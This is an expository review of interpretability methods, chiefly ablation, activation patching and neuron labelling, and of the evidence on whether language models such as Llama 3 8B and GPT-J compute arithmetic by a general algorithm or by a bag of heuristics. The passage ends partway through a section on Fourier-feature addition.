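# Limits of ablation and patching as evidence for how language models do arithmetic

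## Ablation, patching and the two accounts of model arithmetic

Ablation and activation patching are experimental methods for finding which parts of a neural network produce a given output. The experimenter runs the network on an input, overwrites the value of an internal part during the run, and observes the effect on the answer. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. Arithmetic is a popular test case in this field because the right answer is never in dispute and researchers can compare the model's method with several known procedures.

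That comparison has led some researchers to conclude that language models carry out a general procedure for adding and subtracting, and others to conclude that the models combine many narrow rules of thumb, none of which would count as arithmetic by itself. Both camps rely on the same family of interventions, sometimes on nearly the same model. Following one prompt through one network is the easiest way to understand the dispute. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) use "226 - 68 =" as the running example in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, where they argue for the rules of thumb. Their main model was Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta with eight billion parameters and 32 layers.

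### One prompt, from tokens to logits

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. Here there are four: "226", "-", "68" and "=". (The model also puts a marker at the start of every sequence, which carries no information about the problem.) Each token becomes a vector of 4,096 numbers, and that vector is the start of a running total, the residual stream. There is one stream per token position, and every layer adds to it:

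$$h_t^{(l)} = h_t^{(l-1)} + a_t^{(l)} + m_t^{(l)}$$

Here $h_t^{(l)}$ is the stream at position $t$ after layer $l$, $a$ is what the attention heads add, and $m$ is what the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) adds. A layer can remove something from the stream only by adding its negative.

Only attention heads move information between positions, and this model has 32 in each layer. A head working at "=" gives a weight to each position up to and including its own, then adds a weighted sum of transformed copies of their contents to its own stream. Heads cannot read from later positions, so no information about 68 can reach the stream at "226". The streams at "68" and "=" could each hold all the information needed for the subtraction.

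The MLP works on each position separately. In Llama 3 8B, it has roughly 14,000 neurons per layer. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and contributes its own fixed vector scaled by that number. The MLP's output is the sum of these contributions, so it makes sense to ask what a single neuron does.

After the last layer, the model uses only the stream at the final position. It multiplies that stream by a matrix to get one logit for every token in the vocabulary. A logit is a raw score that the model then converts into a probability. If "158" has the highest logit, the model has the answer right.

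Llama 3 suits this kind of work because its tokenizer has a single token for every integer from 0 to 999 (Nikankin and colleagues put the limit at 1,000). The model therefore produces the whole answer in one step, at one position, and the experimenter can track one logit. If it produced "1", "5", "8" instead, it would need three passes through the network, the later ones with earlier digits already in the prompt, and there would be no obvious way to determine how much each pass contributed. GPT-J and Pythia, two older open models, have single tokens only for integers up to 520. Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, used only numbers between 1 and 300. For the original LLaMA, whose tokenizer makes every digit a token, they had to use only problems with single-digit results.

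This convenience limits how widely the findings apply. Qwen and Gemma, two widely used model families, split numbers into digits, and Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, name their dependence on a "cooperative" tokenizer as the biggest limitation of their analysis. Nikankin and colleagues warn that the same analysis might lead to a different conclusion for digit-splitting models, since the methods people learn at school require separate digits. Many of the studies also discard every prompt that the model gets wrong before the analysis begins. They therefore explain only how a few model families succeed on small integers.

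### Removing and replacing parts

Suppose the suspected component is neuron 12439 in layer 24. Nikankin and colleagues found that it fires strongly on subtraction prompts with results between 150 and 180, a range that includes 158.

In *zero ablation*, the experimenter runs the model on "226 - 68 =", sets a neuron's activation at the last position to 0, and lets the run continue. If the logit for 158 drops, the neuron was helping to raise it.

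*Mean ablation* instead replaces the neuron's activation with its average over many prompts, such as all problems with operands from 0 to 300. This average keeps what those prompts have in common but contains no information specific to 226 or 68.

*Resample ablation* replaces the neuron's value with its value on another, randomly chosen prompt, such as "41 + 7 =". The new value is one the neuron takes in ordinary use, but for a different problem.

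All three are called ablation, but the choice between them matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value and not a neutral state for a component. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) propose using the constant that reduces the model's performance the least. Mamidanna and colleagues tried five ways to stop tokens from exchanging information in the early layers of Llama 3 8B. The one that worked replaced each position's state with its average over prompts that share the operator and the token at that position but vary the other operands. With the other four, the restricted model got no answers right.

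In *activation patching*, the experimenter chooses a specific donor prompt, such as "21 + 17 =", whose answer is 38. They store the neuron's activation on the donor, write it into the run on "226 - 68 =", and check whether the output moves away from 158 and towards 38.

Mechanically this is the same operation as resample ablation. The difference is that the donor's answer gives the experimenter a second thing to watch. Stolfo and colleagues, and Nikankin and colleagues after them, score a patch by averaging two relative changes, the rise of the donor's answer and the fall of the original one. For this pair of prompts the average simplifies to

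$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{q_{38}}{p_{38}} + \frac{p_{158}}{q_{158}}\right) - 1$$

with $p$ the probability of an answer before the patch and $q$ its probability afterwards. If a patch lifted 38 from 0.001 to 0.002 and cut 158 from 0.9 to 0.6, the two ratios would be 2 and 1.5, and the score 0.75. The doubling of a tiny probability counts for more here than the loss of a third of a large one.

Tests on single neurons are rarely conclusive, so the main claims concern sets of parts. In a *knockout test*, the experimenter ablates a set, such as every neuron that promotes results near 158, while the model completes "226 - 68 =", and leaves the rest of the model intact. If the model stops answering 158, the set was necessary for that answer.

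A *keep-only test* is the reverse. The experimenter ablates everything outside the set while the model processes "226 - 68 =". If 158 is still the model's top answer, the set was sufficient.

When a test is said to ablate "everything" outside a set of neurons, it is worth checking what "everything" includes. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, run both tests on sets of neurons in Llama 3 models. Their keep-only test on the 8B model ablates MLP neurons from layer 16 onwards and leaves all the attention heads and earlier MLPs intact. They acknowledge this and claim sufficiency only within the late MLPs. A set that is sufficient in this sense still needs half the network to deliver the operands to it in usable form.

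Researchers use the word *circuit* for a subset of components that they claim carries out a task, and they usually report a keep-only test as the circuit's *faithfulness*:

$$F(c) = \frac{m(c) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

In this formula, $m(M)$ is the performance of the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ its performance with everything ablated, and $m(c)$ its performance with only the circuit left. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. Studies define $m$ differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) uses the difference between the logits of the right answer and a counterfactual one. Nikankin and colleagues divide the right answer's logit by the largest logit. Instead of using the formula, Mamidanna and colleagues count how many of the full model's correct answers the circuit retains.

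Neurons may also be the wrong unit to swap. A quantity such as the first operand can lie along a direction in the residual stream that many neurons help to set, so swapping any one of them is of little use. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) finds such directions by training. The researcher proposes an algorithm with a named intermediate quantity, such as "the first operand", and works out what it would answer if only that quantity came from a donor prompt. With "500 - 20 =" as the donor for "226 - 68 =", the predicted answer is 500 - 68, or 432. With the model's weights frozen, an optimiser adjusts a small subspace of the residual stream over many such pairs until swapping in the donor's values there makes the model give the predicted answers. The score is the share of fresh pairs on which the swap does so. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, got good results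 in Llama 3.1 8B with subspaces of 8 to 16 dimensions, out of 4,096. The method's strength is that the hypothesis supplies the training targets, but this is also a reason to be careful with it.

### An algorithm, a heap of rules, or a table

The *algorithmic account* is the claim that one rule, applied in the same way to all operands in its range, produces the answers. Column addition is a familiar example. To compute 226 + 68, it adds 6 and 8, writes 4 and carries 1. It then adds 2, 6 and the carried 1 to get 9, and brings down the 2 to get 294. Subtraction works the same way, with borrowing. If a model worked like this, the part that handles the carry in 226 + 68 would also handle the carry in 415 + 37. The account would be false if the parts that matter for one region of operands were not used in another region that requires the same step.

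The *heuristic account* is the claim that models produce answers by adding up the effects of many narrow rules, each valid for some operands or results. For example, when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, one rule might raise the logits of all the numbers in that range. If the answer is 158, that rule can't single it out. Adding a rule for results that end in 8 leaves 158, 168 and 178, and a second range rule, for results between 130 and 160, leaves only 158. None of these rules subtracts in the ordinary sense, but a rule that depends on the *result* requires some information about it. Either the neuron computes from the operands that the result falls in its range, or an earlier part of the network has already done so. The account would be false if disabling a rule did as much harm on other problems as on the problems it covers, or if the same set of parts handled every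 operand pair by the same steps.

A third possibility is that the model has memorised the answers. Operands from 0 to 300 give 45,451 subtractions with a non-negative result, which a model with billions of parameters could plausibly store. If the model relied only on memorised answers, it would have parts that matter for one operand pair but for none of its neighbours, and it would fail on any pair absent from the training data. Nikankin and colleagues place their "bag of heuristics" between memorisation and a general algorithm, as a collection of memorised rules that each cover many cases.

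The three accounts then look like points on one scale, ordered by how many problems a rule covers. A memorised answer covers a single problem. The range rule for 150 to 180 covers 4,216 of the 45,451 problems, and column subtraction covers them all, as well as those with larger numbers. So the words "algorithm" and "heuristic" exclude each other only once the range of operands is specified. A rule that handles every result below 1,000 and nothing above it is general for Llama 3's single-token numbers but narrow for integers at large. A set of heuristics that covered 0 to 300 without a gap would compute the same function there as column subtraction, so telling the two apart within that range would require looking inside the model, not just at its answers.

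Even then, a neuron that obeys a narrow rule may be a rule of thumb or one step of a procedure. Column addition depends on a small table of memorised digit sums (6 and 8 make 14), and "the result ends in 8" can be a heuristic or the first step of a column subtraction. Feucht and colleagues argue that Llama 3.1 8B has a shared addition procedure built from Fourier features, which represent a number as a position on circles of fixed period, and they too trace it to a small group of specialised neurons. They tested plain addition with operands from 1 to 100, while Nikankin and colleagues studied a closely related model with operands from 0 to 300, so differences in model and operand range do not explain the disagreement away.

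### Where the answer appears

There is much less room for dispute about the rough route that information takes through the network. Stolfo and colleagues first mapped it in 2023 by patching the output of every attention block and every MLP, at every position, in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The effects were concentrated at the last position, in the attention blocks of layers 11 to 18 and the MLPs around layer 20, except for an effect in the first MLP at the operands' positions. They took this to mean that attention carries the operands and the operator to the end of the prompt, where later MLPs turn them into a result.

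They tested that reading with a good control, in which the donor had different operands but the same result as the original, such as 14 + 18 for 25 + 7. Swapping in a part's activation from such a donor should still disturb the output if the part carries operands, but not if it carries the result, which is the same in both. With unrestricted donors, the last-position MLPs in the second half of GPT-J accounted for 40.2% of the total effect of all MLPs (summed on a logarithmic scale). With same-result donors, the share fell to 4.4%. Attention showed no comparable change, and the MLP shares also fell steeply in three other models.

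GPT-J was poor at arithmetic, with 56% accuracy on sums of two numbers up to 100 in a later test by Mamidanna and colleagues, so it matters that the layout has held up in better models. In Llama 3 8B, Nikankin and colleagues identified three heads that each copy one token's information to the last position. L16H21 (head 21 of layer 16) copies the first operand, L2H2 the operator, and L15H13 the second operand. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read the answer from the internal state, succeeded only at the last position and only from layer 16 on. Using a threshold of more than 50% accuracy, Naganna and colleagues put the onset at layer 19.

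Mamidanna and colleagues instead cut connections until the model failed. For problems of the form A + B + C, Llama 3 8B kept 99.5% of its correct answers when no information passed between tokens before layer 15, only layers 15 and 16 could carry information to the last position, and that position then had to finish the computation alone. L16H21 and L15H13 again carried the first two operands. This result is probably consistent with L2H2 being the operator head, even though the experiment blocks its layer, because the averages used for the blocking come from prompts with the same operator and so already contain it. Feucht and colleagues, using DAS on Llama 3.1 8B, found that one of the inputs reaches the last position at layer 15 and that the inputs combine in the MLP of layer 18. In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) found that operands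 in GPT-NeoX-20B appear after attention blocks but never after MLPs, and that the correct result appears only in late layers.

The pared-down network of Mamidanna and colleagues works mainly on bare arithmetic. It kept 85% of Llama 3 8B's correct answers on A + B and 71% on multiplication, but only between 0.1% and 2% on word problems about cookies and on short Python programs. Those prompts must need connections that bare arithmetic does not. The equivalent networks in Pythia and GPT-J kept under two thirds of the correct additions.

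More importantly, it is only a map of locations in the model. We would expect late MLPs whose output depends on the result and hardly at all on the operands whether the model used column subtraction, a few thousand range rules or a lookup table. The location where the answer shows most clearly may not even matter to the model's output. A common way to find that location is the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to an intermediate state or to one component's output to see which tokens it promotes. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports an arithmetic circuit in which the layer 31 MLP has the strongest answer signal of any MLP, adding 15.67 to the right answer's logit on average, but classes that MLP as causally redundant. Removing either of the two late heads with the clearest answer signal, L28H18 and L26H3,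 leaves accuracy at 100%. The output of the layer 20 MLP, which the same analysis describes as building arithmetic features, barely points towards the answer.

Knockout and keep-only tests are supposed to do better than this, because they measure what the answer depends on. Naganna and colleagues, for example, find a set of neurons shared by symbolic problems, word problems and code. Ablating the set ruins the answers, and keeping only that set preserves most of them. They label the neurons by the numerical patterns they respond to, and conclude that shared heuristic neurons implement the arithmetic. But the labels come from observing when the neurons fire. The two tests show that the neurons matter, but they would have given the same results if the neurons had implemented a column method.

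Nor does a high score guarantee that there is only one mechanism to describe. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an even mixture of addition problems and an unrelated task, recalling which object is in which box. The circuit scored 0.92 for faithfulness on the additions, exactly what a circuit found on additions alone achieved, and 0.70 on the boxes, where the addition circuit scored -0.17. It had swallowed two mechanisms and passed both tests. (Variants of addition looked more uniform: of the five pairs they compared, three circuits transferred in both directions and two in one.)

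The inference is that if removing X breaks the answer and X alone restores it, then X computes the answer in manner M, where M is "by column addition", "by a bag of heuristics", or whatever the neurons' labels suggest. The premises concern what the output depends on under a particular intervention, whereas the conclusion is about the steps an untouched model takes to get from 226 and 68 to 158.

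## What knockout and keep-only tests found in arithmetic neurons

To test how the model computes as well as which neurons matter, Nikankin and colleagues (ICLR 2025) labelled each important neuron with the numerical pattern that makes it fire, then used the labels to choose which neurons to ablate. If the labels were meaningless, ablating the neurons labelled "result between 150 and 180" would hurt performance on 226 - 68, which equals 158, no more than on 90 - 20, which equals 70. An ordinary knockout of important neurons doesn't test an explanation of what they compute, which is why this study is still the main evidence for the heuristic account.

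### From whole layers to single neurons

The study covers Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J, none fine-tuned on arithmetic. For each operator, the researchers used 100 prompts to find the circuit and another 100 to evaluate it, keeping only prompts that the model answers correctly.

The share of prompts that filter removes depends on the model. Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions, 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications right. Pythia gets 30% of additions and 4% of subtractions right, so an explanation of how it subtracts covers only that 4%. GPT-J gets 23% of additions and 9% of subtractions right. Both older models score higher on division, but only the integer part of the quotient counts, and half of the valid prompts have the answer 0.

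The first, coarse keep-only test kept all the MLPs and a handful of attention heads and mean-ablated the other heads. In Llama 3 8B, this circuit's faithfulness averaged 0.96 across the four operators. Six heads were enough for addition, subtraction and division, while multiplication needed 20 and reached a faithfulness of only 0.90.

Nikankin and colleagues then patched the neurons of layers 16 to 31 one at a time, at the last position, and ranked them by their average effect on the answer. Very few had a large effect. Keeping the top 200 in each of those layers, about 1.5% of the total, and mean-ablating the others was enough for high faithfulness. Each operator has its own set of 3,200 neurons, and the sets overlap by 54% on average (intersection divided by union), so two operators typically share about 2,240 neurons. The researchers treated the four sets as separate circuits from then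 on.

### How a neuron gets its label

Nikankin and colleagues guessed that in arithmetic each neuron would fire for a numerical pattern, and that its output vector (the fixed vector it adds to the residual stream) would promote numbers that fit the pattern. They plotted the activations of the top neurons over all operand pairs, looked at the plots, and wrote down the types of pattern they saw:

- *Range*: a value falls in an interval. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 fires for sums between 240 and 270, and the ten numbers it promotes most are 250 to 259.
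- *Modulo*: a value leaves a given remainder. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 fires when the result of a subtraction is divisible by 8, and its favourites include 192, 384 and 288.
- *Digit pattern*: a value has certain digits in certain places. Neuron 2919 in layer 31 fires for sums with a 6 in the tens place.
- *Identical operands*: neuron 8806 in layer 30 fires when a subtraction has two equal operands, and promotes 0.
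- *Multi-result*: the neuron promotes between two and four unrelated answers, such as 1, 2, 7 and 8. This type exists only for division.

A heuristic's range, remainder or digit pattern can apply to an operand or to the result. Nikankin and colleagues call a heuristic *direct* when the neuron's output vector promotes the right answers for the pattern. Neuron 10226 in layer 16 fires in additions whose first operand is between 0 and 50, but the numbers it promotes most (922, 169, 322) have no obvious connection to that range. They call this kind of heuristic *indirect* and suppose that it supplies features to later layers.

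An algorithm then compared every neuron with every heuristic. For neuron 12439 in layer 24 and the heuristic "result between 150 and 180", it works like this:

1. Record the neuron's activation at "=" for each of the 45,451 valid subtractions.
2. Apply the logit lens to the neuron's output vector to get a logit for every number. Multiply each activation by the logit of that subtraction's right answer, so that the activation on 226 - 68 is multiplied by the logit for 158. (For indirect heuristics, the algorithm skips this step and uses the bare activations.)
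3. List the subtractions that the heuristic covers. There are 4,216.
4. List the 4,216 subtractions on which the neuron has its highest values.
5. Divide the number of subtractions on both lists by 4,216. If the score is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

Neuron 12439 therefore gets the label only if at least 2,530 of its 4,216 strongest subtractions have a result in the range. A neuron can get several labels, and 91% of the 3,200 neurons for each operator got at least one.

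Nikankin and colleagues chose the 0.6 threshold as a compromise after estimating false matches and misses by hand. It is stricter for some heuristics than for others. A neuron with no relation to the range 150 to 180 would score about 0.09 by chance, so 0.6 is a demanding standard there. But "the first operand is even" covers half of all subtractions, so an unrelated neuron would score about 0.5. Since the algorithm compares each neuron with many ranges, remainders and digit patterns, some of the 91% probably fit their heuristics only loosely.

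A shorter list of possible labels gives a very different figure. In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) picked the 320 neurons of Llama 3 8B with the largest patching effects on addition and tried to label them by the ones, tens or hundreds digit of the result. Only 66 fit a label. Yet a linear classifier could identify each digit with over 90% accuracy from the activations of all 320 neurons. The other neurons evidently carry information about the digits without firing hardest for any one of them, and labels based on the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly miss this information.

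Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. The heuristic types are abstractions that humans recognised in the plots, and the model may not use the same ones. The researchers could not name a pattern in the unlabelled neurons, but these may also belong to the bag of heuristics.

### Ablating by label

The first knockout test removed one heuristic at a time. For each heuristic, Nikankin and colleagues drew 100 prompts that fit it and 100 that did not, set all neurons labeled with that heuristic to zero, and measured accuracy on both sets. On the prompts that fit, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95% to about 66%. For most heuristics, accuracy fell less on the prompts that did not fit.

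When the model loses every neuron that implements a heuristic, it still solves about two thirds of the problems that heuristic is supposed to help solve. Nikankin and colleagues say this happens because some neurons don't fire on prompts that fit their label, and because each prompt draws on several heuristics, so the remaining ones still make the right answer more likely.

In the second knockout, the researchers chose which neurons to ablate separately for each prompt. For 226 - 68, for example, they listed the heuristics that its operands and result satisfy, then ablated a fixed number of the neurons with the highest matching scores for those heuristics. As a control, they ablated the same number of neurons chosen at random from heuristics that the prompt does not satisfy. Ablating the matched neurons reduced accuracy far more than ablating the unmatched ones in all four models, and the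 gap was wider in the two Llama models than in Pythia and GPT-J.

The choice of control matters a lot in these tests. When Du and colleagues zeroed their 320 addition neurons, accuracy fell from 92.0% to 0.3%, while zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. This contrast mostly confirms that the search for important neurons worked, because almost any random sample will miss the few neurons that matter for arithmetic. Nikankin and colleagues compared matched neurons with unmatched ones from the same pool of important neurons, which tests whether the labels pick the right neurons for each problem.

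A knockout can only break an answer, but Du and colleagues also tried to produce a specific wrong one. To change a sum ending in 6 into one ending in 7, they zeroed the 50 neurons most important for a final 6 and set the 50 most important for a final 7 to their average activation on sums ending in 7. The model should then answer 120 + 16 with 137. Over all pairs of digits, this worked 81% of the time in the ones place, 68% in the tens place, and 39% in the hundreds place, even with 100 neurons for the hundreds. Because the model usually gave the predicted wrong answer in the ones and tens places, these neurons do more than support arithmetic in general.

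What these neurons do is still open to interpretation. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) also changed single digits of the answer by patching groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B. They took their results as evidence of a structured process that goes beyond heuristics.

### Training checkpoints and wrong answers

The model's heuristics might have replaced an earlier mechanism during training, or they might have been built on one that is still there. To check, Nikankin and colleagues examined the public training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B every 10,000 steps, from step 23,000 to the final step, 143,000.

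The final heuristic neurons emerged gradually during training. At each checkpoint, the neurons that already had their final label accounted for an average of 79% of the contribution of all heuristic neurons at that checkpoint. In the prompt-by-prompt knockout, removing 25 matched neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every checkpoint. On their project page, Nikankin and colleagues conclude that this makes "the existence of another algorithm-based mechanism unlikely".

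The gradual emergence is good evidence against an abrupt switch between mechanisms after step 23,000. The conclusion about algorithms is weaker, partly because Pythia-6.9B ends its training with 4% accuracy on subtraction. We wouldn't expect to find a subtraction algorithm in it even if better models have one. The knockout is also a poor test for algorithms, because a procedure that produced its answer through these same neurons would fail just as completely if they were removed.

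The heuristic account should also explain the model's mistakes, but the evidence fits it rather poorly. Nikankin and colleagues tested two explanations on 50 prompts that Llama 3 8B gets right and 50 that it gets wrong. The first was that the model has too few heuristic neurons, so some problems have too few matching ones. However, the wrongly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average. The second was that the matching neurons don't fire when they should or promote the right answer too weakly. To test this, they added up each neuron's activation times its logit for the right answer, and the total was slightly higher for the correctly answered prompts.

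They conclude that failures come from weak promotion of the right answer, not from a lack of heuristics. That's plausible but doesn't explain much. If these neurons produce most of the answer, a lower total for the right answer nearly restates that the model got it wrong. The count of matching neurons was a more informative test because it depends only on the labels and the problem, and its result went in the opposite of the expected direction.

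### The same neurons in symbols, code and words

Naganna and colleagues tested whether the labelled neurons were specific to prompts like "226 - 68 =" by looking for them in bare symbols, Python code and word problems. They used Llama 3 8B and two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and 1B. In each format they ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards by patching effect, using a fast approximation to select 2,000 candidates per layer and exact patching to order those. They then took the neurons that ranked near the top in all three formats. The overlap was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included more, which suggests that the formats share a core set of neurons and that each also uses some of its own.

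The keep-only test kept only the shared neurons in the late MLPs and left all attention heads and the earlier MLPs intact. For addition and subtraction, shared sets built from the top 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to that of the full model. Multiplication and division needed larger sets. Ablating the shared neurons made faithfulness collapse, while ablating the same number of random neurons had little effect.

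Naganna and colleagues tested problems that the model solves in one format but fails in another. These are common in multiplication, where Llama 3 8B solves 97% of the problems as Python code but only 75% as bare symbols. They patched the shared neurons' last-position activations from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this repaired over 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85% in multiplication. In division, it repaired about 90% when the successful run used a word problem. When the successful run used code, the results varied and got worse with larger sets of neurons. Patching random neurons repaired almost none of the failures.

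They infer that the model fails in one format because the shared neurons are in the wrong state, rather than because it uses a different circuit. The experiment shows that the same neurons can deliver the answer in every format, but it can't show where the failed run went wrong. The donor run has already solved the problem, so if its late neurons encode 158, copying their activations into the failed run will produce 158 whatever happened earlier in that run. If an attention head had fetched the wrong operand, the shared neurons would also be in the wrong state, and the transfer would still correct the answer.

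Naganna and colleagues also labelled the shared neurons, with the method of Nikankin and colleagues. For addition in bare symbols, they counted these labels:

| Label defined on | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Result: digit pattern | 808 | 631 | 124 |
| Result: remainder | 596 | 490 | 166 |
| Result: range | 387 | 247 | 92 |
| Result: exact value | 22 | 5 | 0 |
| One operand: digit pattern | 222 | 170 | 147 |
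| One operand: range | 167 | 189 | 78 |
| One operand: remainder | 17 | 11 | 32 |
| Both operands: range | 63 | 54 | 20 |
| Both operands: remainder | 22 | 15 | 18 |
| **Share of labels defined on the result** | **79%** | **76%** | **56%** |

These must be counts of labels, not neurons, because the 8B model has 808 digit-pattern labels but only 784 shared addition neurons. The last row, calculated from the others, matters most for the argument. In the 8B model, about four in five labels describe the answer rather than the operands.

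Naganna and colleagues report labels for 594 of the 784 addition neurons, so their 96% figure can only be a share of those 594. For division, 424 of 768 neurons have a label. These counts do not support their statement that nearly all shared neurons receive a label in every format.

A neuron's labels also tend to agree across formats. The researchers found that 54% of the neurons got exactly the same families of label in all three formats, compared with 5% when the labels were shuffled among neurons. Some of this agreement is built in, because a result label depends on the activation multiplied by the logits of the output vector, and the output vector is part of the model's weights, so it is the same in every format. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this.

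### The argument for the heuristic account

Put together, the case runs as follows:

- A few hundred late neurons per layer are enough to produce the right answers, provided that the rest of the circuit delivers the operands.
- Nearly all of these neurons respond to a recognisable numerical pattern.
- Removing the neurons for one pattern hurts problems that fit the pattern more than problems that don't.
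- Removing the neurons for all the patterns that a problem fits destroys the answer, although removing those for a single pattern usually does not.
- So the model produces its answers by adding up the effects of many narrow rules, in no particular order, and uses no general algorithm.

The experiments support the premises reasonably well for Llama 3 and small integers, but the conclusion also requires that the labelled neurons do the arithmetic themselves. If an earlier part of the network had already computed that 226 - 68 is 158, and the labelled neurons only converted that result into logits, the conclusion would be false even if every listed premise were true.

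The knockouts can't rule out column subtraction, because of how the labeling algorithm assigns direct labels. (This objection comes from analyzing the published procedure, not from an experiment.) Suppose Llama 3 8B did subtract by columns and represented 158 in its residual stream by layer 19. It would still need late neurons that promote numbers to raise the logit of 158 above those of all other numbers. A neuron whose output vector promotes 150 to 180 is useful only if it fires when the result is in that range, so training would tend to make it do so. The algorithm would then label it "result between 150 and 180" and match it to 226 - 68. Removing it would lower the logit of 158 but have little effect on 90 - 20, where it is inactive. Both knockouts would therefore give the results Nikankin and colleagues report even if the model subtracted by columns.

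The procedure nearly guarantees this result. For a direct label, the matching score is based on the neuron's activation times its logit for the right answer, which is roughly the neuron's direct contribution to that answer. The prompt-by-prompt knockout therefore removes neurons selected for promoting the right answer, after which the model no longer gives it. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes this as a common problem in the field, where researchers tend to evaluate a set of neurons with a method similar to the one that selected it. The survey cites a proposal by Antverg and Belinkov to use fundamentally different methods for selection and evaluation.

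The best defense of Nikankin and colleagues' result starts from their controls, which compared important neurons with other important neurons. The damage was concentrated on prompts that matched the neurons' labels. Yavuz (2026) reports a much weaker case in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* He selected 12 neurons in a small Qwen model by how much zeroing them hurt its answers to questions about capital cities. Zeroing all 12 cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had no effect, because their values were nearly the same on every question. Nikankin and colleagues instead selected their arithmetic neurons by patching in activations from other problems, so those neurons' values must differ between problems in ways that affect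 the answer.

This reply shows that the neurons carry information about the specific problem, but not that they compute the answer, since neurons that translate a finished result into logits would carry such information too. The control is also imperfect, because the matched neurons were those with the highest scores while the unmatched ones were chosen at random. In addition, a neuron that doesn't match a prompt will usually be less active on it, so setting it to zero changes less.

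Operand labels are stronger evidence because the algorithm assigns them from the activations alone, without the logit of the right answer, and a neuron that responds only to the first operand can't be translating a finished result. If removing the neurons for "the first operand is even" hurts performance on problems with an even first operand more than on others, the selection of answer-promoting neurons doesn't explain it. But only about a fifth of the labels that Naganna and colleagues counted in the 8B model describe operands, and any arithmetic procedure needs to represent its operands.

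Finally, Nikankin and colleagues' probe couldn't read the answer from the residual stream before layer 16, so there is no sign of a finished result before the labelled neurons begin. But those neurons are spread over 16 layers, and the first few layers could compute the result while the rest translate it. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, report such a split in GPT-J, which they think adds by a periodic procedure. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 mainly read the two operands and build a representation of their sum, and those of layers 19 to 27 mainly read that representation and write the answer to the logits. Nikankin and colleagues analysed GPT-J's neurons from layer 17 onwards, so on this reading most of the neurons they labelled there come after the addition is done.

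## The evidence for a structured addition procedure

If many of the labelled neurons only translate a finished sum into logits, an earlier part of the network has to produce that sum. The best-developed proposal is that language models add by rotating points around circles, like adding hours by moving the hand of a clock.

### Numbers as angles

A Fourier feature of period $T$ places the number $n$ on a circle at an angle of $360° \times n/T$. A network can store that position as two numbers, the cosine and sine of the angle. When the period is 10, each step of 1 is a turn of 36°, so 14 lands at 504°, which is a full turn plus 144°. The numbers 4, 24 and 114 land in the same place, so the position encodes only the last digit.

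To add two numbers, you add their angles. For 6 + 8:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Total | Angle of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 144° |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 50.4° |

There is no carrying, because sines and cosines repeat after a full turn, so whole turns don't affect the result. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with a slide rule, which adds by shifting one straight scale along another.

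The circle of period 100 is enough on its own to distinguish the numbers from 0 to 99, but 14 and 15 are only 3.6° apart on it, so a little noise would confuse them. On the circle of period 2, they are on opposite sides. To test how well a model would do without circles, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a straight line to GPT-J's representations of 0 to 99. The fit was nearly perfect ($R^2 = 0.997$), but adding positions along that line gave the right answer for under 20% of sums up to 100, while GPT-J itself got over 80% right.

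The difficulty for a network is that it stores coordinates and not angles, so it needs the identities

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

Every term on the right multiplies a function of one operand by a function of the other. A weighted sum can't compute these products, so a nonlinear part of the network has to, and the MLPs are the obvious candidates. Researchers first found this procedure in small networks trained on modular addition, where it was named "Clock".

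### A helix in GPT-J

Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the Clock in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. With a short instruction before each sum, GPT-J got 80.5% right, compared with the 23% that Nikankin and colleagues measured with bare prompts and a wider range of numbers.

They started with how GPT-J represents a single number. They ran it on each integer from 0 to 360 and applied a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different periods, to the residual stream after the first layer. There were clear peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The numbers from 0 to 99 also lay roughly along a line, with a sharp break at 100. Combining the line and the circles gives

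$$h_a = C\,B(a)^{\top}, \qquad B(a) = \left[a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots\right]$$

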